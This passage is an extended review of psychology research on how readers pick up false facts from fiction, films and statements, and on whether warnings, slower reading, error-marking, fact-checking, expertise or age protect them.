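Readers still benefited from correct facts stated by a narrator they distrusted. Correct answers rose from 30% after the neutral version to 54% when she stated the facts correctly. Perhaps a correct name reminds readers of something they half know, which gives them a reason to accept it even from a poor source.

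In the first experiment, much of the measured effect came from participants learning falsehoods in the ordinary way rather than neglecting what they knew. They answered only 31% of the questions correctly after the neutral version, so they didn't know most of the facts. Averaged over the two narrators, misleading references raised story errors by 32 percentage points but lowered correct answers by only 9. The second experiment bears more directly on knowledge neglect. A non-credible narrator reduced errors by 14 points and increased correct answers by 12, which suggests that readers who distrusted her often used what they knew instead. But that experiment had only about 26 people in each group and didn't separately check what each of them knew.

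The study also drew much attention to the narrator. Participants read in a full-page introduction that the researchers were interested in what people think about storytellers, and Wanda kept mentioning her memory, at one point saying that it would let her forget "these useless facts". Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose. In earlier experiments, Sparks and Rapp used a preface to describe a minor character as trustworthy or untrustworthy. In three out of four cases, they found no effect of credibility on the inferences readers drew.

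The type of unreliability may matter too. In the first experiment, credibility made a difference of 13.9 points in the medical story but only 2.8 in a story about an ocean voyage. Houghton and colleagues suggest that the careless medical student seemed ignorant, whereas the narrator of the voyage just seemed odd. A post hoc comparison of two stories can't establish this explanation, but it led them to make Wanda's expertise so prominent.

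Houts left readers to notice for themselves that the narrator was unreliable. Each of her stories began with either two true claims or two blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pilgrims first sailed on the Titanic. The third claim was either true, a plausible error or an implausible one. The opening falsehoods made readers less accurate when the third claim was true, but had no comparable effect when it was false. This is almost the opposite of what Houghton and colleagues found, and it means that distrust can lead readers to miss correct information without protecting them from errors. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict. Telling readers outright that a narrator has a poor memory may give them a clearer reason for doubt than a couple of mistakes, which some may blame on the author.

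Another open question is whether readers discount a narrator's claims as they read or only when answering questions later. In the third experiment by Houghton and colleagues, participants saw the story one line at a time and spent no longer on lines with false facts than on lines with correct ones, whoever was narrating. The errors were plausible, so readers may have checked them as usual and found nothing wrong. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, had characters of high or low credibility make claims that conflicted with general knowledge, and concluded that a speaker's credibility does affect how readers check such claims. Credibility may therefore affect reading mainly when an error is blatant enough for readers to notice.

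### Errors that readers work out for themselves

A text can mislead readers even when no single sentence in it is false. Suppose a sailor in a story sets out across the largest ocean in the world, and a page later the crew are halfway across the Atlantic. A reader who combines the two sentences will conclude that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, although that claim appears in neither sentence.

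Butler and colleagues wrote stories in which readers could deduce a true or false claim about the world by combining two references. On a later general knowledge test, participants gave answers that the stories implied but never stated. They did so whether the claims were true or false, and whether the two references came one after the other or many sentences apart.

Readers who check one sentence at a time can miss an implied error. If a story says that a crew is halfway across the Atlantic, the sentence seems plausible because ships cross the Atlantic every day. To catch the error, the reader has to connect it with a statement a page earlier that the crew is crossing the largest ocean, which she may have forgotten. However, readers who don't connect the two statements won't draw the false conclusion, so they won't remember it either.

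### Beyond short stories and trivia

Most of these experiments used short pieces of fiction containing a few false facts that had little to do with the plot. People learn more about the world from news, textbooks and articles, where they expect the facts to be right. A 1999 study by Strange and Leung found a narrative equally persuasive whether it was labelled fiction or news, so the label may matter less than one would think. Historical novels and films blur the distinction further because they mix real events with invented ones.

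The comparison between stories and lists suggests that factual writing could mislead readers more than fiction, because people read it for the individual facts. But a good article connects its facts in an argument or explanation, and readers may process it more like a story. A reference list or a revision sheet is closer to the lists in the experiment.

The source also affects whether people believe what they read in factual texts. Houts describes a study by Henkel and Mattson (2011) in which people read little-known claims, such as that Nairobi is the capital of Congo, from a book or website labelled reliable or unreliable. They were more likely to believe claims from sources labelled reliable. Few of them would have known that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, so the study mostly shows whom people trust when they have little knowledge.

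Research on news has mainly looked at headlines. People rate a false headline as more accurate if they have seen it before, even when it goes against their politics, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary *Prior exposure to misinformation increases its perceived accuracy*. Entirely implausible headlines were the exception, which matches the small effect of repeating absurd trivia. A headline can also mislead readers of an article whose facts are all correct. Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that a misleading headline impaired readers' memory for the facts below it.

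The best evidence on longer explanatory texts concerns subjects that readers know little about. In *Mere Plausibility Enhances Comprehension*, Abendroth and Richter (2021) studied texts on unfamiliar scientific controversies. They found that readers quickly form superficial beliefs about the subject, use them to judge what comes next, and understand information better if it seems plausible. An early error in such a text might therefore make later errors that agree with it easier to accept. This would not be knowledge neglect, however, if the reader had no earlier knowledge of the controversy.

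Writers of factual texts also give reasons for their claims. Research on persuasive stories has found that strong arguments make the most difference to readers who doubted the claim beforehand. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, came closer to this kind of reading by using one extended text in which characters discuss everyday matters such as tooth-brushing and seat belts. When a text argues for a false claim, a wrong answer afterwards is harder to interpret, because the reader may never have thought of the fact she knew, or she may have remembered it and been persuaded by the argument anyway.

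## Warnings, more time and highlighted errors

A reader who knows that Moscow is the capital of Russia can reject a story's claim that St. Petersburg is the capital, if she thinks to compare the claim with what she knows. Researchers have tried to prompt that comparison by telling readers that a story contains mistakes, by making the story easier or slower to read, and by marking the phrases that need checking. These methods rely on the reader to recall the correct fact, and most have failed.

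### General warnings

Researchers had good reason to expect warnings to work, because warnings protect people against other memory errors. In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus found that a warning helped eyewitnesses resist misleading details in a report they were about to read. In a well-known laboratory trick, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" and later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. They make this mistake less often if they have learned about the trick beforehand.

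Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students about errors in stories, either before or after they read them. Neither warning made the students rely less on the stories when they took a general knowledge test. They repeated errors even about well-known facts, though less often than about obscure ones.

A warning before reading could help students notice errors in the text. A warning after reading can only make them more suspicious of the answers that come to mind during the test. Both failed, so warned readers apparently don't catch more errors or screen their answers more carefully.

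An experiment described in The Conversation had the same two-week gap between test and stories as *Creating illusions of knowledge*. Participants did worse on the second test than on the first, even though the experimenters had warned them that the stories might contain false information. The drop shows that a warning isn't enough to prevent harm, but not how much worse participants would have done without one.

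An eyewitness who hears that a report is unreliable can ignore all of it and answer from what she saw, but a reader who ignored a whole story would lose its correct facts. Suppose the reader learns that two of a story's six facts are wrong, but not which two. If she has no idea which ocean is the largest, the story's answer has a two-in-three chance of being right, so it makes sense for her to use it.

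If she does know which ocean is largest, the warning gives her a reason to check, but it doesn't identify the sentence to check or remind her of the Pacific. She has to remember the warning for several pages while following a plot, then stop at a name that looks normal. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same kind of general warning.

### Easier prose and more time

Making stories easier to read didn't make warned readers any less suggestible. In their second experiment, Marsh and Fazio warned every participant and used some stories at a sixth-grade reading level, suitable for children of 11 or 12, and others at a twelfth-grade level. The easier stories should have helped if warned readers intend to check the facts but are too busy following the story.

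Easy prose may also make errors harder to notice. Song and Schwarz found that people missed the wrong name in the Moses question more often when the print was easy to read. If simple sentences have the same effect, that could cancel out the benefit of having more attention to spare. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but it gives writers no reason to think a plain style will help readers catch mistakes.

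In 2008, Fazio and Marsh reported that when they slowed down the presentation of stories, participants gave more story errors on the later test. More time had seemed promising because of earlier findings. In eyewitness research, people told to read a report slowly noticed more discrepancies than people told to read it quickly, and slow reading also made them more resistant to misleading details. Slower presentation also reduces false memories for words.

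The word-list trick suggests why. Extra time helps people remember which words were on the list, and so realise that "sleep" was not. But a story error really was in the story, so readers who don't spend some of the extra time checking it just remember the wrong answer better.

Slow reading may help eyewitnesses because they have an obvious reason to compare the report with the event they have just seen, whereas few people read a sea story to check its geography.

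Rushing people doesn't seem to make them more gullible either, at least when they judge repeated statements. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected time pressure to strengthen the illusory truth effect because people would have less chance to retrieve what they knew and would rely more on fluency. In three experiments, time pressure did not increase the effect. Judging single statements is a different task from reading a story, but both sets of results suggest that lack of time is not the main reason people fail to use their knowledge.

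### Pointing out what to check

Readers might check more if they didn't have to work out which parts of a story are claims about the real world. Eslick and colleagues printed in red some of the phrases that needed evaluating, so that readers only had to decide whether each one was correct. Some of the facts were familiar enough for readers to spot an error, while others were more obscure.

Printing a story's errors in red backfired, making readers more likely to give them as answers, even when the errors contradicted well-known facts. Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers adopt errors because they fail to check them, not because they can't tell which information needs checking.

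Red print marked a phrase for readers to evaluate but didn't mean the phrase was wrong. Readers who looked closely at a phrase and noticed no error probably just remembered it better, as seems to have happened when people filled in missing letters in a story.

A mark that reliably means "wrong" is more useful. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, participants scored 83% when the experimenters had marked the errors and 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. But they were correcting a text, not answering questions about it later, and someone has to check a text before they can mark its errors.

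### Judging every sentence

In Marsh and Fazio's third experiment, participants pressed a key each time they noticed an error in the story. This made them less suggestible, although the stories still misled them somewhat. Readers in the 2008 research benefited similarly when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error.

This task, unlike a warning, repeatedly reminds the reader to check, so she can't put off the decision or forget about it once the plot becomes interesting. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction for accuracy on their own, but can if something keeps reminding them.

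In a *Research Bulletin* summary of the 2006 experiments, Dreyer (2013) reports that readers repeated only 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. This figure may overstate how well detection protects readers, because people tend to catch errors about the facts they know best, and they would probably have repeated fewer of those errors even without catching them.

The errors that readers miss limit how much this method can achieve. If readers notice a share $d$ of the errors and later repeat a share $r$ of those, and if they repeat a share $m$ of the errors they miss, the share of all errors that they repeat is

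$$d\,r + (1-d)\,m$$

Anything that makes people read a text more closely can raise both $d$, which helps them, and $m$, which harms them. The table uses 5% for $r$, as in Dreyer's summary, and the other inputs are invented.

| How people read | Errors noticed ($d$) | Missed errors repeated ($m$) | All errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10% | 30% | 27.5% |
| At a slower pace | 12% | 35% | 31.4% |
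| With phrases in red | 15% | 40% | 34.8% |
| Judging every sentence | 50% | 35% | 20.0% |

If closer attention raises $m$ from 30% to 35%, readers have to notice 25% of the errors instead of 10% to avoid repeating more of them. Slow presentation and red print may therefore fail because they improve memory for the text more than they improve checking. Judging every sentence may work because it makes readers notice enough errors to outweigh the improved memory. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often people repeat missed errors after each kind of reading.

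Even people who are looking for errors can miss most of them. In *Trust issues*, adolescents who were asked to find the errors on an inaccurate website found fewer than half on average. About 43% of the 366 whose site had errors of meaning found none, compared with about 31% of the 368 whose site had typing errors. Some may not have known enough to recognise the errors of meaning, so knowledge neglect may not explain all of these misses.

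### Warnings about history films

History teachers sometimes show popular films that get part of the history wrong. Butler, Zaromb, Lyle and Roediger (2009), in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, used such films to compare general and specific warnings. Participants studied accurate texts on historical topics and watched film clips that partly agreed with the texts and partly contradicted them. Before each clip, they received a general warning, a specific warning about the false information, or no warning. A week later, they took a test on the texts.

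Watching a clip helped participants remember facts that the film and the text agreed on. Where the two conflicted, participants often gave the film's version, in some cases as much as half the time, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. Many gave these wrong answers confidently, and some thought they had read them in the text.

The specific warning substantially reduced these errors, but a general reminder that films can be inaccurate did not prevent them. In WashU's press release *Historical movies help students learn, but separating fact from fiction can be challenge*, Andrew Butler says the specific warning "completely negated" the film's misleading effect, but the published summary of the research reports only a substantial reduction.

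Education Week (2009) reports that the study involved 54 undergraduates. It gives the general form of a specific warning as "the film presented it this way but it really happened like this". The viewer learns which claim is false and what really happened, so she doesn't have to spot the error or recall the correct fact on her own.

Teachers also ask students to find a film's mistakes as an exercise in critical thinking. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested this exercise in two experiments, reported in a follow-up with the same main title, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*. Each film contained one claim that contradicted a text the participants studied, and the researchers told some participants to watch for inaccuracies. These participants later repeated the films' errors as often as the others did. Even people who had caught an error sometimes gave it as an answer. Participants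 repeated far fewer errors when the researchers gave them feedback about what the films had got wrong.

Looking for errors helped readers of stories but not viewers of films. One possible reason is that viewers forget an instruction given at the start of a film as the plot moves on, whereas readers who judge every sentence are regularly reminded of the task. Films also give viewers a lot to watch and listen to besides the historical facts.

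It is less clear why people repeat errors they have caught, because catching an error can also strengthen memory for the truth. In eyewitness experiments, Higham and colleagues (2017) found that a later, misleading account of an event improved people's memory of the event if they noticed the discrepancy. They explain this with a theory about noticing a change and later recollecting it. Under that theory, someone who catches an error in a film may be worse off if she later forgets having caught it, because she may still easily recall the film's version.

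The film experiments don't quite test knowledge neglect, because participants learned the correct facts from a text they studied for the experiment instead of knowing them for years. The questions were also about the text, so participants had a clear reason to disregard the film. A general warning should have been easier to act on here than with fiction, so its failure is further evidence against relying on one.

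Specific warnings identify the error and also give the correct fact, so these experiments can't show which part of the warning helps. Scientific American suggests that viewers mark the film's claim as false in memory and remember the accurate version. Other research suggests that the correct fact matters more. Red print showed readers where to look without telling them the answer, and it made them more suggestible, but Mullet and colleagues protected readers by having them study the correct answers just before the stories. An experiment could settle the question by telling some viewers only which claim is false, others only the correct fact, and a third group both.

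A teacher can give a specific warning only about mistakes she already knows are in the film. The test came just a week after the film, and the protection may wear off after that. Butler told Live Science that students might eventually forget the warning and remember only the false information.

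## Fact-checking, editing and looking things up while reading

Even without a teacher to point out false claims, a reader can edit a text by changing whatever she thinks is wrong. This demands more than pressing a key when she notices an error. To correct a sentence that calls St. Petersburg the capital of Russia, she has to recall "Moscow" and write it while the error is in front of her. Rapp and colleagues hoped editing would protect readers but knew it might backfire, as red print and slower presentation had.

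### Correcting a story with a pencil

They used a 19-page story, "The Kidnapping", about a day in the lives of some college students. The characters' conversations included 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false, and a second version made the true claims false and the false ones true. One false claim was that frequent toothbrushing leads to gum disease. When 30 other students saw the true and false versions of each claim side by side, they picked the true one 92% of the time on average, though only 68% for the least familiar claim.

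In the first experiment, 28 students read the story, worked on puzzles for seven and a half minutes, and then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They were wrong 29.4% of the time after reading a false claim and 14.5% after a true one. To find out whether the false claims had misled them or the true ones had helped, the researchers gave 28 other students a detective story of about the same length that mentioned none of the topics. These students were also wrong 14.5% of the time, so the true claims had made no measurable difference and the false ones had about doubled the errors.

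Some of those errors may have come from persuasion. The character who warns against toothbrushing cites a newspaper article and compares hard brushing to rubbing sandpaper on the teeth and gums. The researchers also didn't check what each reader knew.

Next, 28 students read the same story with a pencil and instructions to change any statement they thought was inaccurate. They were wrong 18.5% of the time after false claims and 14.1% after true ones. This 4.4-point gap was too small to be reliable, but that doesn't prove there was no real difference. A direct comparison with the first experiment was also inconclusive, because editing reliably narrowed the gap in only one of the three analyses.

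The third experiment was a better test because it randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, to highlight its errors or to correct them. Rapp and colleagues also reworded the test statements and removed the arguments for each claim, which shortened the story by about 1,500 words. Half of the unrelated statements on the test were now true, so participants couldn't do well just by rejecting everything the story hadn't mentioned.

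| Task | Wrong after true claims | Wrong after false claims | False claims marked, out of 8 | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 9.4% | 19.5% | – | 19 min 41 s |
| Highlighting | 12.5% | 12.5% | 4.91 | 22 min 53 s |
| Correcting | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.66 | 24 min 8 s |

False claims again doubled the errors of students who only read, even without any arguments to support them. Among students who highlighted or corrected errors, false claims led to no more wrong judgements than true ones. The error rate was 8.6% for correcting and 12.5% for highlighting, or about 22 and 32 wrong judgements out of 256 in each group. That difference is too small to show that writing a correction helps more than just spotting the error.

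Highlighting helped here, although red print had not, probably because the experimenters chose the red phrases, whereas students highlighted only claims they had already judged to be wrong.

In the two groups that marked the text, students marked an average of 5.3 of the eight false claims and 0.7 of the eight true ones, so they weren't simply objecting to everything. After a true claim, those who corrected the story were hardly more likely to be wrong than those who only read it.

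They spent about four and a half minutes longer on the story than students who only read it. When Rapp and colleagues adjusted for reading time, the tasks still reduced the harm from false claims. That adjustment is rough, because total reading time doesn't show whether a student spent the extra minutes on false claims or on grammar. But extra time alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, given the earlier results with slower presentation.

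### Where the remaining errors came from

Students who corrected the story marked 71% of the false claims. They later misjudged 4.0% of the claims they had marked and 26.8% of those they had missed. For every 100 false claims, that is about 3 errors from the 71 marked and 8 from the 29 missed, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors came from missed claims. Students who highlighted misjudged 2.4% of marked claims and 22.6% of missed ones. By the same calculation, about 86% of their errors came from missed claims.

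These figures are approximate. They add up to 11 errors per 100 false claims for the students who made corrections, but that group's actual rate was 8.6. This is partly because the separate rates for marked and missed claims come only from the 56 of the 64 students who had both kinds, so a student who marked all eight false claims doesn't count towards either rate. Averaging across students also gives a lot of weight to anyone who missed only one claim and then got it wrong, because that student's error rate for missed claims is 100%.

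Students chose which claims to mark, so the lower risk of adopting marked claims (4%, compared with 27% for unmarked ones) may not be due to marking. The 5% figure for acknowledged errors in earlier research has the same weakness. Someone who is certain that seat belts save lives would probably have judged the statement about them correctly without marking it.

Differences in knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers assigned students to the tasks at random. If correcting had no effect, the students who did it would have been wrong about 19.5% of the false claims, the same as those who only read. They were wrong about only 4.0% of the claims they marked, so they would have had to be wrong about 57% of those they missed, more than twice the actual figure. The task must therefore have prevented some errors.

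It is harder to say whether it prevented them only on marked claims, because nobody can observe how often the same students would have been wrong about those claims without a pencil. Each row of this table gives one possibility that fits the overall rate of 19.5%.

| Errors without the task, claims students marked | Errors without the task, claims students missed | Effect of the task on marked claims | Effect of the task on missed claims |
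|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.5 points fewer | 7.3 points more |
| 16.5% | 26.8% | 12.5 points fewer | none |
| 11.0% | 40.0% | 7.0 points fewer | 13.2 points fewer |

Rapp and colleagues found that students who marked errors did no better on the false claims they missed than the reading-only group did on false claims in general. They concluded that readers benefit only when they spot and mark an error. However, missed claims are probably harder than average, so students might have done even worse on them without the marking task. In that case, the task could have helped with claims that students left unmarked, perhaps because they read the whole story more warily.

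An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which claims each reader has to check, so that checked and unchecked claims are equally hard on average.

### Checking only some of the claims

Salovich, Anya Kirsch and David Rapp ran similar experiments with single statements instead of a story. Participants rated each statement either for accuracy or for how interesting it was, then answered open questions such as "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" Half of the statements were about well-known facts and half were about obscure ones, according to published norms.

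In the third experiment, 224 people recruited online read 80 statements, half of them false. One group rated every statement for interest, another rated every statement for accuracy, and a mixed group rated a random half for interest and the other half for accuracy. The table shows their answers to questions about the false statements.

| Rating task | False answer, well-known facts | Correct answer, well-known facts | False answer, obscure facts | Correct answer, obscure facts |
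|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest only | 16% | 61% | 21% | 30% |
| Mixed group, interest | 9% | 72% | 19% | 29% |
| Mixed group, accuracy | 7% | 75% | 19% | 32% |
| Accuracy only | 7% | 75% | 18% | 29% |

Rating statements for accuracy cut false answers about well-known facts by more than half. People who rated some statements for accuracy and others for interest did almost as well, even on the statements they rated only for interest. The statements to rate for accuracy were chosen at random, so the benefit for the other statements can't come from people choosing to check what they knew best.

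Salovich attributes this to an evaluative mindset, a tendency to keep checking from one statement to the next. A more mundane explanation is that the two ratings came in random order, so participants never knew which rating was next and had reason to check every statement. Either way, people can benefit from checking claims that nobody asked them to check. This makes it more plausible that correcting a story also helps with the claims a reader doesn't mark, though rating a statement for accuracy isn't the same as noticing that it is false.

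Rating accuracy made no reliable difference for obscure facts. In the first of these experiments (171 participants), people who had read only a related statement answered 79% of the easy questions correctly but 29% of the hard ones. Most therefore had nothing in memory to check an obscure statement against.

When people rated the accuracy of statements about well-known facts, they also gave more correct answers, 75% compared with 61%. A reader can reject a false claim without recalling the true one. Salovich cites work by Weil and Mudrik suggesting that people can tell that a macadamia isn't a berry just because the two words don't fit together. If participants had only done that, they might have left more answers blank. The increase in correct answers suggests that they recalled what they knew while reading, or at least that rating accuracy made it easier to recall later.

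The instructions warned everyone that some of the statements were false, but for people who didn't rate accuracy, this warning was no more effective than the general warnings in story experiments. In the first experiment, even people who rated accuracy gave the false answer to 8% of the easy questions after reading it, compared with 2% after reading a related statement that didn't contain it.

### Prompts that don't mention each claim

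Few people will rate every sentence they read, so Salovich also looked for prompts that could get people to check what they read on their own. In one experiment, 232 undergraduates rated 40 statements for interest and answered questions about them. The researchers then told some students, chosen at random, that false statements had influenced them more than the average person, and told others that the influence had been less. A third group received no feedback.

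All of the students then read 40 new statements, again rating them for interest. Those who had received either kind of feedback gave fewer false answers and more correct ones than those who had received none. Praise seems to have reminded students of the problem, as criticism did, rather than making them complacent. In another experiment, telling participants that the researchers were monitoring their use of false information had a similar effect.

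These prompts are easier to give than a correction for every claim, but students received them between two rounds of the same task. Students who had just learned that the first round measured their resistance to false statements could easily guess the purpose of the second. A single reminder in everyday life may do less. Salovich cites a preregistered study that failed to replicate the finding that a brief accuracy prompt makes people less willing to share false content. Its researchers thought that the effect, if real, might be about half as large as previously reported, and that it fades with time.

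To make the setting more realistic, Salovich turned the statements into tweets. Participants who judged the tweets' accuracy repeated fewer errors and gave more correct answers than those who rated how interesting the tweets were or how likely they would be to "like" them. People scrolling through a feed normally decide what interests them or what to "like" rather than what is accurate.

### Doubting an answer or looking it up

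A reader who misses an error in the text can still reject it when she answers a question about it. In *Can confidence help account for and redress the effects of reading inaccurate information?*, Salovich, Donovan and colleagues (2020) returned to the story about toothbrushing and asked students how sure they were of each judgement. The students were less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, which suggested that they might avoid errors by leaving out the answers they doubted.

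When the researchers let students say they were unsure, students made fewer wrong judgements but also fewer correct ones. The option didn't specifically remove the influence of the false claims. Students evidently doubted some things they knew, as well as some false claims they had read in the story.

Looking up a doubtful answer could be more useful than withholding it. Suppose a reader answers 100 questions after reading a story, and the story leads her to repeat its errors in 20 of her answers. She feels unsure about 8 of those 20 and about 15 of the other 80. If she leaves all 23 blank, she avoids 8 errors but may lose up to 15 correct answers. If she looks up all 23 in a reliable source, she corrects the 8 errors and keeps the correct answers. The other 12 errors remain because she feels sure of them and doesn't look them up.

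Donovan (2020), in *You Could Look it up*, tested whether people use less of the false information they have read when they can search online. Participants read fictional stories containing false facts and could use the internet when answering questions afterwards. Internet access reliably reduced their use of false information in a general adult sample, and a second experiment replicated the result with a different sample. Most story experiments forbid participants to look anything up, so they may overestimate how often people would repeat a story's errors in daily life.

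Unlike checking from memory, an online search can help with facts a reader never knew, but she still has to decide to search. In the second experiment, Donovan recorded participants' screens to see how they searched. In the third, Donovan tested a way to get people to search more often. In the fourth, ten people thought aloud as they worked.

People choose what to look up, so comparing the answers they looked up with those they didn't would have the same problem as comparing marked and missed claims. The fairest comparison is between people whom the experimenter randomly allows to search and people whom the experimenter forbids to.

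### Checking facts one doesn't know

Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *Are you sure?*, tested whether checking claims also helps students learn new material. They used plausible statements about history that few undergraduates would know, such as the false claim that tomatoes originally came from Ecuador. Participants in the truth-checking group guessed which statements were true, then saw each one labelled as true or false. A second group saw the same statements already labelled. In the first two experiments, a third group read only the true statements.

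Everyone then filled in words missing from the true statements. Finally, they saw each false statement next to its correct version and chose the one they thought was true. The analyses of the three experiments included 232, 245 and 165 people.

| Experiment | Task | Missing words recalled | Correct version chosen | Time per true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True statements only | 48% | 66% | – |
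| 1 | Labelled statements | 47% | 72% | – |
| 1 | Truth-checking | 45% | 74% | – |
| 2 | True statements only | 42% | 67% | 6.1 s |
| 2 | Labelled statements | 37% | 68% | 4.7 s |
| 2 | Truth-checking | 50% | 65% | 8.5 s |
| 3 | Labelled statements | 36% | 68% | 5.1 s |
| 3 | Truth-checking | 40% | 59% | 7.8 s |

Truth-checking didn't improve recall in the first experiment, where participants saw statements in groups of five and knew that one in each group was false. Arcos and colleagues suspected that participants had stopped reading carefully once they found a statement that seemed false, so the second experiment showed one statement at a time. Recall was then 13 percentage points higher with truth-checking than with labelled statements. In the third experiment, which added a 12-minute video before the tests, the advantage shrank to 4 points, which could be due to chance.

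The truth-checking group also took much longer over each statement, and in the third experiment they were worse at rejecting the false ones, choosing the correct version 59% of the time, compared with 68% for people who had seen the labels from the start. The researchers had excluded 63 of the 228 participants because of a software fault or because they hadn't attempted the recall test, so the two groups may not have been fully comparable. The second experiment showed no such harm, and in the first, the truth-checking group rejected false statements better than people who had never seen them.

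If the harm is real, it may have come from guessing. Participants could hardly tell true statements from false ones, and they got about 70% right mainly by calling most statements true. They must have accepted most of the false statements before seeing the labels, and some may later have remembered their own answer better than the correction. They were also told that tomatoes didn't come from Ecuador, but not that the correct answer was Peru. Arcos and colleagues think people would have chosen the false versions less often if they could have studied the correct ones.

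## Whether expertise and age protect readers

The undergraduates who had to guess whether tomatoes came from Ecuador knew little that would help them check the claim. A food historian would have known the answer for years and used it often. If people neglect knowledge mainly because they rarely use it, experts should seldom accept false claims about their own subject.

Cantor and Marsh tested whether expertise protects readers by having graduate students in biology and history watch for errors while answering questions about both subjects. One question was in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil, although they went to California in 1849 to look for gold. Each group was expert in only one subject, so its answers about the other show how hard those errors were to catch without special training.

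Students missed fewer errors in their own field, and they later gave fewer of those errors as answers. But they still missed some, even when the researchers printed the errors in bold and underlined them, so they probably weren't skipping over the words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that experts, like everyone else, sometimes judge truth by a shortcut instead of retrieving the fact. Partial matching would explain the forty-niners question in the same way, because oil, like gold, comes out of the ground and made fortunes in California, and a historian knows this better than most people.

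The experts in the experiment knew there were errors to find, an advantage they don't have in ordinary reading. A historian reading a magazine would probably miss more. On the other hand, the experts were graduate students, and people who have taught a subject for thirty years may do better.

### Knowing more facts and using them more readily

Experts could adopt fewer errors because they know more of the facts in a text. But expertise would reduce knowledge neglect only if it made them better at using the facts they know, so that the right answer comes to mind when a sentence contradicts it.

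A group's overall suggestibility mixes the two. If the group knows a share $k$ of the facts, and reading an error adds $s_K$ points to the error rate for known facts and $s_U$ points for unknown ones, the overall figure is

$$k\,s_K + (1-k)\,s_U$$

In this invented example, two kinds of expert have the same overall score for different reasons.

| Readers | Facts known | Suggestibility, known facts | Suggestibility, unknown facts | Overall |
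|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 20 points | 40 points | 28 points |
| Experts who know more facts | 90% | 20 points | 40 points | 22 points |
| Experts who use their facts more readily | 60% | 10 points | 40 points | 22 points |

Researchers can tell the two kinds of expert apart by testing everyone's knowledge and comparing experts with novices only on facts that each person has shown she knows. The experts who merely know more facts then score 20 points, the same as the novices, while the other experts score 10.

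This comparison still counts a fact as known whether a novice barely picked out the right answer on the check or an expert has used the fact every week for years. If experts do better on known facts, it may be because they hold those facts more firmly or because they have a habit of consulting what they know, and the analysis can't separate these explanations.

### Two reasons why older adults might adopt fewer errors

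Brashier (2018), in *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan*, suggests that older people's general knowledge, like an expert's, is well rehearsed and highly organised. It also lasts; decades after leaving school, people still recognise about 90% of their classmates. However, memory for recent events and for where information came from declines with age.

Both changes could lower adoption. The ratio model of recall, $e/(f+e)$, shows how, again with invented strengths for the fact and the error.

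| Reader | Fact ($f$) | Error ($e$) | Error comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult | 8 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Reader with weaker memory for the text | 8 | 1.4 | 15% |
| Reader with richer knowledge | 19 | 3.4 | 15% |

An older reader with weak memory for the text and one with richer knowledge are equally likely to repeat a story's error about something they know, but they should differ on facts they never knew. The reader with weak memory will pick up less of what the story says about those facts, true or false, than a young adult does, while the reader with richer knowledge will pick up as much.

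Marsh and colleagues found in 2005 that healthy older adults adopted errors from stories, but fewer than younger adults did. The stories had even smaller effects on people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. Low adoption therefore need not be a sign of good judgement, since Alzheimer's disease does not improve general knowledge. It does impair memory for recent events, and Marsh and colleagues concluded that the harm from false references in the stories depended more on that kind of memory than the benefit from correct ones did.

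The stories affected the people with dementia most when something reminded them that the stories might contain the answers. They evidently still remembered some of what they had read, but didn't think to use it without a reminder.

Healthy older adults adopt fewer errors from stories than younger adults do, and forgetting the story seems to matter less here than it does in Alzheimer's disease. In *Age differences in suggestibility to contradictions of demonstrated knowledge*, Umanath (2016) reports three story experiments in which older adults learned as much from the stories as younger adults did. The older adults also knew more of the facts beforehand, as expected. When they had stable access to a fact, they relied on it more heavily than younger adults did, and this made them less suggestible.

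### Whether older adults catch more errors

Older adults might also be less suggestible because they notice more errors as they read, but findings on this conflict. Goring (2023) cites work by Umanath and Marsh in which older and younger adults caught errors at about the same rate, and another experiment in which older adults fell for the Moses illusion more often.

Goring's doctoral thesis compared 114 young adults (average age 25) with 89 older ones (average age 66) on Moses-type questions. The older adults both caught and missed more of the errors. This is possible because an error counts as caught or missed only if the person knows the correct fact. Suppose young adults know the facts behind 60 of 100 distorted questions, and catch 30 of the errors and miss 30. If older adults know 80 of the facts, and catch 40 and miss 40, they catch and miss more errors than the young adults, but both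 groups catch half of the errors they know enough to notice.

Older adults caught more errors than young adults did, and differences in accumulated knowledge statistically accounted for all of that advantage. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that older adults caught more errors because they knew more facts, and that greater vigilance isn't needed to explain the difference. Among the young adults, scores on a test of rational thinking predicted error detection better than knowledge did. The older adults' advantage was larger when the questions had complicated grammar.

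If older adults don't catch a larger share of errors, most of their protection must come later, when they answer questions. This fits well with the experiment in which they fell for the Moses illusion more often than young adults. Missing a wrong name did not make them more likely to repeat it on a later test, and after falling for a distorted question, they were more likely than young adults to give the right answer when asked directly.

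In this experiment, the distorted questions lowered correct answers on the knowledge check by similar amounts in both age groups, from 84% to 77% among older adults and from 74% to 66% among young adults. Uneven drops could have produced a false difference between the ages.

### Repeated falsehoods in old age

Brashier and colleagues asked whether knowledge protects older adults from the illusory truth effect. Earlier studies had found that repetition swayed old and young about equally, but those studies used claims that hardly anyone could have checked from memory, such as one about which airline had flown the most passengers between continents.

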